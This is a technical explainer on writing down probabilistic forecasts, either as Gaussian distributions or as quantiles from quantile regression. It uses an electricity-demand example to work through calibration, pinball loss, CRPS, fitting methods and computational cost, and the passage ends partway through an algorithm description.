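# Quantile regression and Gaussian forecasts as ways to represent a predictive distribution

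## What is a predictive distribution, and how do the two approaches write one down?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability for every value a future quantity might take, while a point forecast gives a single value. Forecasters usually write it down in one of two ways. They can assume the quantity follows a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve, also called Gaussian) and report its mean and standard deviation. Or they can report a list of quantiles, which are cut points with a stated share of the probability below each, without assuming a shape. Quantile regression estimates these cut points from data.

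Take tomorrow's electricity demand in some region, and suppose the best single forecast is 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh). The grid operator has to decide how much generating capacity to hold in reserve, and the 100 is no help with that. If demand is as likely to land above the forecast as below it, an operator who schedules exactly 100 GWh will run short half the time. On a mild spring day demand might reliably come within 3 GWh of the forecast. In a heatwave, when air conditioning depends on a temperature nobody knows yet, the forecast could easily miss by 20. The point forecast is 100 on both days, and the sensible reserve is very different. (Errors whose spread changes with circumstances in this way are heteroscedastic.)

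Other fields have the same problem. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of probabilistic methods, mentions health authorities planning hospital capacity and financial risk managers, whose work depends more on the tails, or far ends, of the distribution than on the expected outcome.

### From one number to a distribution

The predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecast assigns to all possible values of a future quantity, given what the forecaster knows now. A forecast of Friday's demand should have a wider distribution on Monday than on Thursday night, when the forecaster knows more about the weather.

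Several functions describe the same distribution. The cumulative distribution function, F, gives the probability that the outcome will be y or less, so it rises from 0 to 1 as y increases. The density, f, is the slope of F, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The quantile function, Q, is the inverse of F. For a quantile level τ (the Greek letter tau) between 0 and 1, the quantile Q(τ) is the value at which F reaches τ. For example, Q(0.5) is the median, and 90% of the probability lies below Q(0.9).

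Two quantiles define a prediction interval. For example, the range from Q(0.1) to Q(0.9) holds 80% of the probability, with 10% on each side, and forecasters call it the central 80% interval.

### The same forecast written twice

If the demand forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, its 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are 87.2, 100 and 112.8. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles of any normal distribution are 1.28 standard deviations below and above the mean.

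The Gaussian version needs only a mean and a standard deviation, which together determine the whole distribution. It puts the chance of demand above 130 at 0.13%, and its 0.99 quantile at 123.3. These figures depend on the assumed bell shape, and the forecaster may never have seen a day with demand of 130. A normal distribution is also symmetric, so its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles always lie equally far from its median. A forecaster who thinks a heatwave could push demand far up, and that nothing comparable could push it far down, cannot express this with any choice of mean and standard deviation.

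The quantile version commits the forecaster to much less: 10% of the probability lies below 87.2, 40% between 87.2 and 100, another 40% between 100 and 112.8, and 10% above that. The worried forecaster could report 90, 100 and 125 instead. The three quantiles don't specify how the probability is distributed inside each band or how far the outer bands extend. If the top 10% is spread evenly from 112.8 to 200 instead of from 112.8 to 115, the quantiles don't change, but the mean rises by more than 4 GWh. A finer quantile grid (the fixed set of levels at which a model reports quantiles), such as 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, leaves less unspecified, but it still doesn't determine how the lowest and highest 1% are distributed.

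Here the two versions match wherever both specify a value, because the quantiles came from the Gaussian. In practice a forecaster fits one or the other directly to data, and the results can differ a lot.

The two approaches have different histories. Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares, which fits a mean, in 1805, and Carl Friedrich Gauss soon justified it by assuming that errors follow the bell curve. The textbook forecast is still a fitted mean with the standard deviation of the leftover errors. Minimising absolute errors, which fits a median, goes back further, to Ruđer Bošković around 1760. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended it from the median to every other quantile. They generalised the minimisation problem that yields the quantiles of a sample to linear models, where the quantile depends on other variables. Koenker and Hallock (2001),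 in *Quantile Regression*, applied the method to chief executives' pay, food spending and infants' birth weight.

Forecasting practice took longer to move from points to distributions, though meteorologists moved early. By 2007, the Bank of England was issuing its inflation forecasts as distributions, and financial risk managers were doing the same for portfolio values (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007, *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*). Energy forecasters moved later. *Probabilistic energy forecasting*, a paper on the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, still described a literature made up mostly of point forecasts. The competition set probabilistic tasks on load, price, wind and solar power.

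### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

One outcome can hardly show that a probability was wrong. If demand comes in at 115, above the 0.9 quantile, the forecast may still be right, since demand should exceed that quantile on one day in ten. Checking the probabilities takes a long run of forecasts and outcomes.

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*, give the usual definition, that the outcome falls at or below Q(τ) with probability τ for every level τ. Coverage applies the same check to intervals by comparing the share of outcomes that fall inside with the stated probability. Over 1,000 daily forecasts, about 800 outcomes should fall inside the central 80% intervals.

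People who forecast with normal distributions sometimes use another test, variance calibration. For example, across all days with a forecast standard deviation of 10, the mean squared error should be 100. Küppers and colleagues point out that passing this test guarantees calibrated quantiles only if the forecasts have no bias and the outcomes are normally distributed around the forecast mean.

The probability integral transform, or PIT, checks calibration at all levels at once. Each day's PIT value is F(y), the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the one that happened. For the demand forecast and an outcome of 115, it is 0.933. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many days, so their histogram is flat.

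Miscalibration changes the shape of the PIT histogram in recognisable ways. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, simulated 100,000 outcomes from a normal distribution and plotted the PIT values of deliberately wrong forecasts. The table rescales three of their cases to the demand example, where the true distribution has mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The percentages follow from the normal distribution function.

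| Forecast mean and standard deviation | PIT values in the lowest tenth | PIT values in the highest tenth | Coverage of the 80% interval | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 10 (correct) | 10% | 10% | 80% | flat |
| 105 and 10 (too high) | 21.7% | 3.7% | 74.5% | slopes down to the right |
| 100 and 7.5 (too narrow) | 16.8% | 16.8% | 66.4% | ∪, high at both ends |
| 100 and 20 (too wide) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99.0% | ∩, a hump in the middle |

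A perfect forecast produces a flat histogram, but an imperfect forecast can produce one too, as a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues shows. Each day nature draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and issues exactly that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the long-run distribution of the outcomes. A third forecaster, borrowed from the meteorologist Hamill, is wrong every day. Its forecast is half a unit too high, half a unit too low, or too wide, each with probability one third. Over 10,000 simulated days, all three forecasters had essentially flat histograms, the third because its errors cancel almost perfectly in the aggregate.

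The ideal forecaster differs from the climatological one in sharpness, which is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. Their 80% intervals have the same coverage, but the ideal forecaster's is 2.56 units wide and the climatological forecaster's is 3.62. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, while calibration also depends on the outcomes, so a forecaster can become sharper just by claiming more certainty. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration, and most of the field has adopted this rule.

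### Three scores

To rank two forecasters, we need a single number that reflects both properties. A scoring rule provides one by comparing each forecast with the outcome. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs.

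Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that rewarding a forecaster with the forecast's density at the outcome encourages overconfidence. In the demand example, a forecaster who believes demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 expects a reward of 0.028 for reporting that distribution. Reporting instead that demand is certain to fall between 92 and 108, with every value equally likely, raises the expected reward to 0.036.

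The scores below don't have this flaw. All are penalties, so lower is better. (Gneiting and Raftery write theirs as rewards, with the opposite sign.)

**Log score.** Taking the logarithm of the density repairs the failed candidate. The log score is −log f(y), the negative natural logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome y. For a Gaussian forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ it is

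½ log(2π) + log σ + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The middle term penalises a wide forecast, and the last penalises an outcome far from the mean. With an outcome of 115, the demand forecast scores 0.92 + 2.30 + 1.13, or about 4.35. Minimising the average log score over past data is the same as maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution. The score depends only on the density at the outcome, so probability placed just beside it earns no credit. A list of three quantiles has no density, so it has no log score until someone specifies the distribution's shape between and beyond them.

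**Pinball loss.** This one grades a single quantile. If the forecast of the quantile at level τ is q, the loss is

τ (y − q) when the outcome y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) when y is below q

Pinball loss is an absolute error that weights undershooting and overshooting differently. At τ = 0.9, each GWh by which the forecast falls short adds 0.9 to the loss, and each GWh by which it overshoots adds 0.1. *Canopy Tree Height Estimation Using Quantile Regression* (2026), a study of tree heights measured by remote sensing, works through τ = 0.2, where overshooting has the larger weight, 0.8 per unit. The correct quantile has the lowest average pinball loss.

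If the outcome is 115, the 0.1 quantile of 87.2 is 27.8 too low, and weighting that error by 0.1 gives a loss of 2.78. The median's loss is 7.5, half its absolute error of 15. The 0.9 quantile of 112.8 is only 2.2 too low, but its error is weighted by 0.9, so its loss is 1.98.

**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score grades the whole distribution. It compares F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, which is what the cumulative distribution function of a perfect, certain forecast would look like, and adds up the squared gap:

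CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. An equivalent form is easier to picture. Draw two values X and X′ independently from the forecast; the CRPS is the expected distance from X to the outcome, less half the expected distance between X and X′. For the demand forecast and an outcome of 115 those two parts are 15.59 and 5.64, which leaves 9.94.

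For a Gaussian forecast nobody needs to draw samples or integrate anything, because Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With z = (y − μ)/σ, and with φ and Φ for the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal,

CRPS = σ [ z (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

An outcome of 115 gives z = 1.5, and the formula becomes 10 × (1.5 × 0.8664 + 0.2590 − 0.5642) = 9.94.

The CRPS is in the units of the outcome, here GWh. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, it equals the absolute error, so we can compare a distribution directly with a point forecast. When demand turns out to be 115, a point forecast of 100 scores 15 and the Gaussian scores 9.94. When demand is exactly 100, the point forecast scores better, with 0 against 2.34. If the Gaussian is the true distribution, the point forecast averages 7.98 and the Gaussian 5.64. The CRPS can also distinguish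 forecasters that a PIT histogram cannot. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the ideal forecaster's expected CRPS is 0.56 and the climatological forecaster's is 0.80.

Far from the mean, CRPS grows at a nearly constant rate as the error increases, while the log score of a Gaussian forecast grows increasingly fast. If demand reaches 140 GWh, four standard deviations above the mean, the Gaussian's CRPS is 34.4 and its log score is 11.2. Another 20 GWh of error adds 20 to the CRPS. It adds 10 to the log score, compared with 2 for the first 20 GWh of error. A few extreme days can therefore dominate the average log score of Gaussian forecasts.

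Pinball loss and CRPS turn out to be the same measurement at different scales. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels from 0 to 1:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss of Q(τ) at level τ) dτ

*TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a pretrained model for tabular data, splits the integral at the level F(y). The score penalizes quantiles below that level for falling short of the outcome and quantiles above it for overshooting. In the demand example the split comes at 0.933, and the quantiles above it contribute only about 0.01 of the 9.94 total. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen omit the factor of 2 from the identity, which would halve the score.

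When a model reports only a finite grid of quantiles, evaluators have to approximate the integral. *SPECTRA* (2026), a paper on energy forecasting, uses twice the mean pinball loss over the levels in the grid, and *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) relies on the same approximation to treat training on pinball loss as training on CRPS. The accuracy of the approximation depends on the grid. For the demand forecast and an outcome of 115, the exact CRPS is 9.94. The three levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give 8.17, the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 give 11.02, and the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 give 10.04. Evaluators comparing a Gaussian forecast with a set of quantiles should therefore compute the Gaussian's quantiles at the same levels and average the pinball loss for both. Comparing the closed-form CRPS of one with the grid approximation of the other can create or hide a gap for reasons unrelated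 to forecasting skill.

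## How is each forecast fitted to data?

Fitting a forecast means choosing its parameters so that it scores as well as possible on past data. Forecasters usually fit a Gaussian with the log score and quantiles with pinball loss. The five observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with no predictors, are enough to show both.

### Least squares and one constant spread

Without its constant term, the log score of a Gaussian forecast, also called the negative log-likelihood, is

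ℓ = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

If σ is the same for every observation, only the squared errors in the total depend on μ, so the best mean is the least-squares mean. This still holds when μ is a function of predictors such as temperature. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero shows that the best σ² is the average squared error.

The mean of the five observations is 4. The squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 36, which average 10, so the standard deviation is 3.16. (Many textbooks divide by 4 instead of 5 because the mean is estimated from the same data, which would give 3.54 here.) The 0.7 quantile of a normal distribution is 0.524 standard deviations above the mean, so the 0.7 quantile of this forecast is 5.66.

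Anyone with a point forecast and a record of its errors can do this in a minute, but the resulting forecast is equally wide on a mild spring day and in a heatwave.

### Letting the spread vary

One remedy is to estimate today's spread from recent errors. GARCH (generalised autoregressive conditional heteroscedasticity), a standard model of volatility in finance, does this with one equation:

σ²ₜ = α₀ + α₁ ε²ₜ₋₁ + α₂ σ²ₜ₋₁

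Here εₜ₋₁ is the previous forecast error. The coefficient α₁ sets how strongly the variance reacts to a new error, and α₂ sets how slowly the reaction fades. In the demand example, suppose α₀ = 10, α₁ = 0.2, α₂ = 0.7 and yesterday's standard deviation was 10 GWh. If yesterday's forecast missed by 20 GWh, today's variance is 10 + 80 + 70 = 160, and the standard deviation rises to 12.6 GWh. If yesterday's forecast was exactly right, the standard deviation falls to 8.9 GWh. *From biased point forecasts of electricity demand to accurate predictive distributions* (Chęć, Uniejewski and Weron, 2026) applies this equation separately to each hour of the day, so yesterday's error at 6 p.m. affects today's variance at 6 p.m.

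GARCH widens the forecast only after the errors have grown. It doesn't use tomorrow's weather forecast, even one that shows a heatwave.

Nonhomogeneous regression makes the spread a function of predictors known in advance. In weather forecasting, one such predictor is the variance of an ensemble, a set of runs of the same model from slightly different starting conditions. Errors tend to be larger on days when the runs disagree more, but ensembles are typically biased and too narrow. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) proposes correcting both faults with a regression that produces a Gaussian forecast, with a mean that is linear in the ensemble members and a variance that is linear in the ensemble variance.

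Mayer, Baran and colleagues, in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, apply a variant to seven solar plants in Hungary. They have one control run and 50 perturbed runs:

μ = α₀ + α₁ (control run) + α₂ (mean of the other runs)

σ = exp(β₀ + β₁ log S²)

where S² is the variance of the 50 runs. The exponential keeps σ positive, and the whole model has five coefficients. Because a plant can't produce less than nothing or more than its capacity, they also move any probability beyond those two limits onto the limits themselves.

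A neural network can replace these fixed formulas with two output units, one for μ and one for σ, which can both depend nonlinearly on any input. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Temporal Convolutional Neural Network* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2019) keeps σ positive by passing the second unit's value z through log(1 + eᶻ). Nix and Weigend introduced networks of this kind in 1994 and trained one by minimising the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. This is still the standard method, though it has a well-known weakness.

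### Why joint training can stall

Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each output a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For one observation, the gradients of the negative log-likelihood are

∂ℓ/∂μ = (μ − y) / σ²

∂ℓ/∂σ² = (σ² − (y − μ)²) / (2σ⁴)

The gradient for the variance is zero when the predicted variance σ² equals the squared error, so training moves it towards the typical squared error for similar inputs. The gradient for the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance.

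Suppose the error and the predicted standard deviation are both 3 GWh on a mild day and both 20 GWh on a heatwave day. Under least squares, each day's influence on the predicted mean is proportional to its error, so the ratio is 20 for the heatwave day to 3 for the mild day. The Gaussian likelihood divides each error by the predicted variance, which gives 20/400 = 0.05 for the heatwave day and 3/9 = 0.33 for the mild day. The heatwave day then has less than a sixth of the mild day's influence.

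If heatwave days really are noisier, giving them less weight is right, because a noisy observation carries less information about the mean. But if the error is large only because the network hasn't learned the pattern yet, the predicted variance rises to match the error and shrinks the correction to the mean, so the error persists.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that training on the Gaussian likelihood can work badly even on a task that should be easy, fitting a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with very little noise (standard deviation 0.01). A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while the same network trained on the Gaussian likelihood still had a poor fit after 10 million.

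The network first learns roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matches the leftover errors. Errors above and below the line balance, so there is little push to bend it. Eventually the network starts to fit one part of the curve, the predicted variance there shrinks, and those points gain weight at the expense of the rest. Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in how often training draws each point, with the chance of drawing a given point in the badly fitted region falling from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. In another of their tests, on predicting how an object moves after an agent acts on it, the neglected points mattered most because they captured the physical interactions.

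They proposed a fix called β-NLL. It multiplies each observation's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that multiplier as a constant when taking gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

(μ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0, β-NLL is the ordinary likelihood, and with β = 1, its gradient for the mean is that of squared error. The β-NLL paper recommends starting at 0.5. Squared-error training had the best mean predictions, or statistically tied for the best, on all 12 standard regression datasets tested. The ordinary likelihood did so on 5, and β-NLL on 6 to 9, depending on β. So β-NLL recovers part of the accuracy lost with the ordinary likelihood, but on some small datasets a network that also predicts a variance still predicts the mean less accurately than one trained on squared error.

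Other fixes change what the network outputs. In the natural parametrisation, it outputs η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²). The gradient with respect to η₁ is μ − y, which is not divided by the variance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this form in its experiments because joint training is otherwise unstable. In particle physics, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that the extra stability can reduce accuracy when the data contain no noise. Replacing the Gaussian with a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails, also steadies training. In tests by Seitzer and colleagues, it generally gave better likelihoods but less accurate means than β-NLL.

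Another approach is to train in stages. *Tactile Reconstruction of Contact Task Frames and Forces for Hybrid Force/Motion Control* (2026), a paper on touch sensors for robots, describes a network that did not converge reliably when its variance depended on the input from the start. It did converge with one variance shared across inputs, so the researchers trained it that way first, then let the variance depend on the input and continued training at a lower learning rate.

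Later work disagrees about how common the stall is. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), which studies datasets where some target values are rare, also derives that a large variance suppresses updates to the mean. But in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) mostly did not find the stall. They trained large networks on molecules, photographs of faces and two tabular datasets, and stopped training only when the mean's error on held-out data stopped improving. For predicting people's ages from photographs, the average error was 4.86 years with the plain Gaussian likelihood and 4.88 with a constant variance. They suspect that earlier reports of the stall came from stopping training too soon, when the held-out likelihood was best.

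Early stopping can't be the full explanation, since the sine-wave network had 10 million updates. Network size may be part of it. Seitzer and colleagues also saw better fits from larger networks, and Jordahn and colleagues studied only networks large enough to memorise their training data.

A worse problem in large networks is that the variance collapses. If the predicted mean passes exactly through a training observation, the loss there is ½ log σ², which falls without limit as σ shrinks to zero. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that without regularisation (a penalty on complicated functions) the loss has no finite minimum. Penalising only the mean or only the variance doesn't help. With both penalties, they find a fairly narrow range of settings between those where the network memorises the data and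 those where it predicts a flat mean and treats everything else as noise.

The jointly trained networks in the tests by Jordahn and colleagues did collapse in this way. Their variances shrank almost to zero, although the networks often still ranked the observations correctly from least to most uncertain. Multiplying all the variances by one constant, estimated on held-out data, restored the scale. Jordahn and colleagues then trained the mean alone, froze it, and fitted the variance on held-out data as a linear function of the network's internal layers. This simpler method matched or beat joint training on most datasets, and in one test 200 held-out observations were enough. It is probably the first thing to try for anyone who already has a good point forecaster.

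### Fitting a Gaussian by minimum CRPS

The log score isn't the only way to fit a Gaussian. Its closed-form CRPS works too, and its gradients are much tamer. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, derive them with z = (y − μ)/σ:

∂CRPS/∂μ = 1 − 2Φ(z)

∂CRPS/∂σ = 2φ(z) − 1/√π

Under the CRPS, the gradient for μ stays between −1 and 1 and the gradient for σ between −0.56 and 0.23, however extreme the outcome. Under the likelihood, both can grow without limit. With σ = 10, an outcome four standard deviations from the mean gives a σ gradient of magnitude 1.5 under the likelihood and 0.56 under the CRPS. At eight standard deviations, the magnitudes are 6.3 and 0.56. Brunzema and colleagues needed this stability to train models on the models' own multi-step forecasts, where gradients under the likelihood could be orders of magnitude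 larger. The bounds apply only to the gradients for μ and σ, so gradients inside the network can still be large.

Minimum CRPS also weakens the mechanism behind the stall. For small errors, its gradient for the mean is about 0.8 (μ − y)/σ, which divides the error by the standard deviation instead of the variance, as β-NLL does with β = 0.5. The table compares the pull on the mean from the mild day and the heatwave day.

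| Loss | Mild day (error 3, σ = 3) | Heatwave day (error 20, σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (halved) | 3 | 20 |
| Gaussian likelihood | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CRPS | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Minimizing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives slightly less precise estimates than maximum likelihood when the errors are normal. In a simulation in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017), with 1,000 samples of 500 normal draws each, estimates of σ varied slightly less under maximum likelihood. Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues compared the two methods for regressions with a changing spread in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (2018). According to R-bloggers' *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), they found maximum likelihood slightly more efficient when the assumed distribution was right and minimum CRPS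 more robust when it was wrong.

For the five observations, minimizing CRPS gives a Gaussian with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 2.6, while maximum likelihood gives mean 4 and standard deviation 3.16. The fits differ because the observation of 10 has less influence on the CRPS fit. The 0.7 quantile is 4.8 under the CRPS fit and 5.66 under maximum likelihood. A large gap between the two fits suggests that the normal shape is wrong.

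### Fitting quantiles

Quantile regression relies on the fact that the correct quantile minimises the expected pinball loss. To see why, write F for the true distribution function and q for the forecast of the quantile at level τ, and raise q by a tiny amount. For every outcome above q, the loss falls at rate τ. For every outcome below q, it rises at rate 1 − τ. Outcomes land below q with probability F(q), so the slope of the expected loss is

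(1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The slope of the expected loss is negative when F(q) < τ and positive when F(q) > τ, so the expected loss is smallest at the τ-quantile, where F(q) = τ. This does not require F to have a particular shape.

To fit a forecast to data, we replace the expected loss with the average loss over the observations. Here are the total losses for the five observations at τ = 0.7, for several candidate values of q.

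| Candidate q | Loss from observations below q | Loss from observations above q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 × (2 + 1) = 0.9 | 0.7 × (1 + 7) = 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.8 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 5.66 (Gaussian fit) | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 × (9 + 8 + 7 + 6) = 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

The total loss falls by 0.5 per unit between 3 and 4 and rises by 0.5 per unit between 4 and 10, so the fitted 0.7 quantile is 4. If the largest observation were 100 instead of 10, the quantile would still be 4, but the Gaussian's 0.7 quantile would rise to 42.5. The fitted quantile depends on how many observations lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are.

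With predictors, the quantile becomes a function of them. Linear quantile regression assumes that it is a weighted sum, x·β, and chooses the weights β that minimise the total pinball loss. Pinball loss has a kink, so there is no formula like the one for least squares, but the problem turns into a linear program. For each observation i, let uᵢ be the distance by which the outcome lies above the fitted line and vᵢ the distance by which it lies below. Then choose β, u and v to

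minimise Σ [τ uᵢ + (1 − τ) vᵢ]

subject to yᵢ = xᵢ·β + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0

At the best solution, at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero for every observation, so the sum equals the pinball loss. If no predictor is redundant, some optimal line passes through as many observations as it has coefficients. This is why the answer for the five observations, which has a single coefficient, equals one of them. Standard solvers can handle the linear program, but they search iteratively, while least squares requires solving only one set of linear equations.

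Quantile regression requires solving a separate optimization problem for each quantile level. Chęć and colleagues do this for 99 levels. Mayer and colleagues use all 51 ensemble members as predictors, so each level has its own 52 coefficients, while their entire Gaussian model has five.

A neural network can predict the quantiles at all levels at once, with one output unit per level. The loss for an observation is the sum of the pinball losses across the levels. Chen and colleagues use the same network body with either two outputs trained on the Gaussian likelihood or one output per quantile trained on the summed loss. Mayer and colleagues' network has 51 outputs. The pinball loss has a kink at zero that can cause problems for gradient descent, so they smooth it by replacing the absolute error |u| with u²/(2ε) within a distance ε of zero and with |u| − ε/2 elsewhere. With ε = 10⁻⁸, the change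 is negligible except at the kink.

The gradient for each output is −τ when the outcome is above that output and 1 − τ when it is below. The loss contains no predicted variance, so the stall that Seitzer and colleagues described does not occur. However, the summed loss does not prevent the 0.8 output from exceeding the 0.9 output, which is called quantile crossing.

The CRPS is twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels, so fitting a Gaussian by minimum CRPS amounts to quantile regression at every level at once, with the quantile at each level τ constrained to equal μ + σΦ⁻¹(τ). All the quantiles therefore depend on just μ and σ. A quantile network with a fine grid of levels minimises nearly the same loss without this constraint.

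### The mean, the spread and the shape

People often say that a forecast "assumes normality" when they mean something else. A Gaussian regression makes three separate assumptions:

- **Mean:** the centre of the distribution depends on the predictors in the way the model says.
- **Spread:** so does the standard deviation.
- **Shape:** once the mean and the spread are right, the remaining errors follow the bell curve.

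A mistake in a forecast's spread can look like a mistake in its shape. Suppose errors are exactly normal every day, with a standard deviation of 3 GWh on mild days and 20 GWh on hot days, and that the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster who fits one constant spread gets 14.3 GWh. The pooled errors have a sharp peak and heavy tails, so a test will reject normality even though only the spread is wrong. Overall coverage also looks nearly right, since the 80% intervals contain 82% of outcomes, but they contain practically all outcomes on mild days and only 64% on hot days.

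When the mean of a Gaussian forecast is wrong, the fitted variance can grow to cover the error. For example, if demand rises in both cold and hot weather but the model's mean is a straight line in temperature, a flexible variance will increase at both ends of the temperature range. The forecast may still be roughly calibrated, but it will be much wider than it needs to be.

In their electricity study, Chęć and colleagues fed their regressions for Germany either the grid operator's point forecast, which is biased, or a corrected version. With a normal distribution whose mean and spread both depend on predictors, the corrected input cut the average pinball loss from 525.8 to 484.6. Holding the spread constant raised the loss to 488.2. Replacing the normal distribution with a Student's t gave 484.7, and a four-parameter distribution that allows skewness gave 485.9. The pattern was similar in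 New England, but in Poland the varying spread didn't help. The mean mattered most in these data, and the shape hardly mattered. However, errors close to normal are unsurprising for national demand, which adds up millions of consumers. The ranking may not carry over to a single shop or solar plant.

Quantile regression doesn't assume a shape for the distribution, but it does assume a form for how each quantile depends on the predictors. A linear quantile regression can therefore fail even when the errors are normal. Suppose such errors have a variance of 25(1 + x), as in a nonhomogeneous regression, and the mean is 100 for every value of the predictor x. At x = 0, 3, 8 and 15, the standard deviation is 5, 10, 15 and 20, and the 0.9 quantile is 106.4, 112.8, 119.2 and 125.6. The quantile follows a curve that flattens as x grows, so a linear 0.9 quantile will be too high at some values of x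 and too low at others. A Gaussian model with the right formula for the variance gets every quantile right. A quantile network could also learn the curve if it had enough data at each value of x.

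## How much more computing do many quantiles need?

Predicting ninety-nine quantiles can take thousands of times as much computing as predicting a mean and a standard deviation, or almost the same amount. It depends mostly on whether the model needs a separate fit for each quantile level. Linear models and most boosted trees do, but neural networks can learn all the levels in one fit.

### Linear models

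A least-squares fit with n observations and k coefficients takes roughly n × k² multiplications to set up k equations, plus a little work to solve them. Chęć and colleagues fit a separate regression for each hour of the day, with 14 coefficients and 208 weeks (1,456 days) of training data. One least-squares fit of that size takes about 1,456 × 14² ≈ 285,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a millisecond. Estimating a constant standard deviation adds almost no computation, since it only requires averaging the squared errors.

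A Gaussian forecast takes more computing when its standard deviation depends on predictors. No formula gives all the coefficients at once, so the software improves them step by step, and each step takes about as much computing as a least-squares fit. But there are still only 24 models to fit each day. Quantile regression at 99 levels requires solving 99 × 24 = 2,376 linear programs per daily update. The test period in the electricity study lasted 1,831 days, so refitting every day requires solving about 4.35 million linear programs for each market.

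For most of two centuries, calculations like this were impractical. Gauss objected that the absolute-error criterion "resists analytic treatment", and Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Melly (2019), in *Fast algorithms for the quantile regression process*, attribute the long dominance of least squares mostly to its simplicity. The simplex algorithm, which Barrodale and Roberts adapted to median regression in 1974, made the calculations practical.

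Some optimal line passes through as many observations as it has coefficients, so the simplex algorithm starts with a line through that many observations and swaps one observation for another as long as a swap lowers the loss. To fit a single constant to the observations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with τ = 0.7, it could start at 2, where the total loss is 8.0, move to 3 (6.5) and then to 4 (6.0), and stop there because the loss at 10 is 9.0. Larger samples need more swaps, and each swap takes longer, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of observations.

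Interior-point methods start well inside the set of allowed solutions instead of moving from corner to corner, and they add a penalty that becomes very steep near the set's boundary. Each step minimises a quadratic approximation of the penalised problem. The method then weakens the penalty and repeats, so the path ends at the optimum on the boundary. A step takes about as much computing as a least-squares fit, and the number of steps grows slowly with the sample size.

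Chernozhukov and colleagues timed the simplex and interior-point methods on simulated wage data, using one processor core. With 500,000 observations and 76 predictors, one median regression took 622 seconds by simplex and 21 seconds by the interior-point method. With 8 predictors the times were 17 and 13 seconds, so the interior-point method's speed advantage depends heavily on the number of predictors.

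### Discarding observations and reusing neighbours

Portnoy and Koenker (1997), in *The Gaussian hare and the Laplacian tortoise*, combined interior-point methods with a preprocessing step that shrinks the problem. (The hare is least squares, and the tortoise is Laplace's method of absolute errors.) A fitted quantile depends only on which side of the line each observation falls, so an observation that is clearly above the line doesn't need individual attention. The algorithm works as follows:

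1. Fit the quantile on a small random subsample.
2. Use this rough line to guess which of the remaining observations lie well above or well below the true one.
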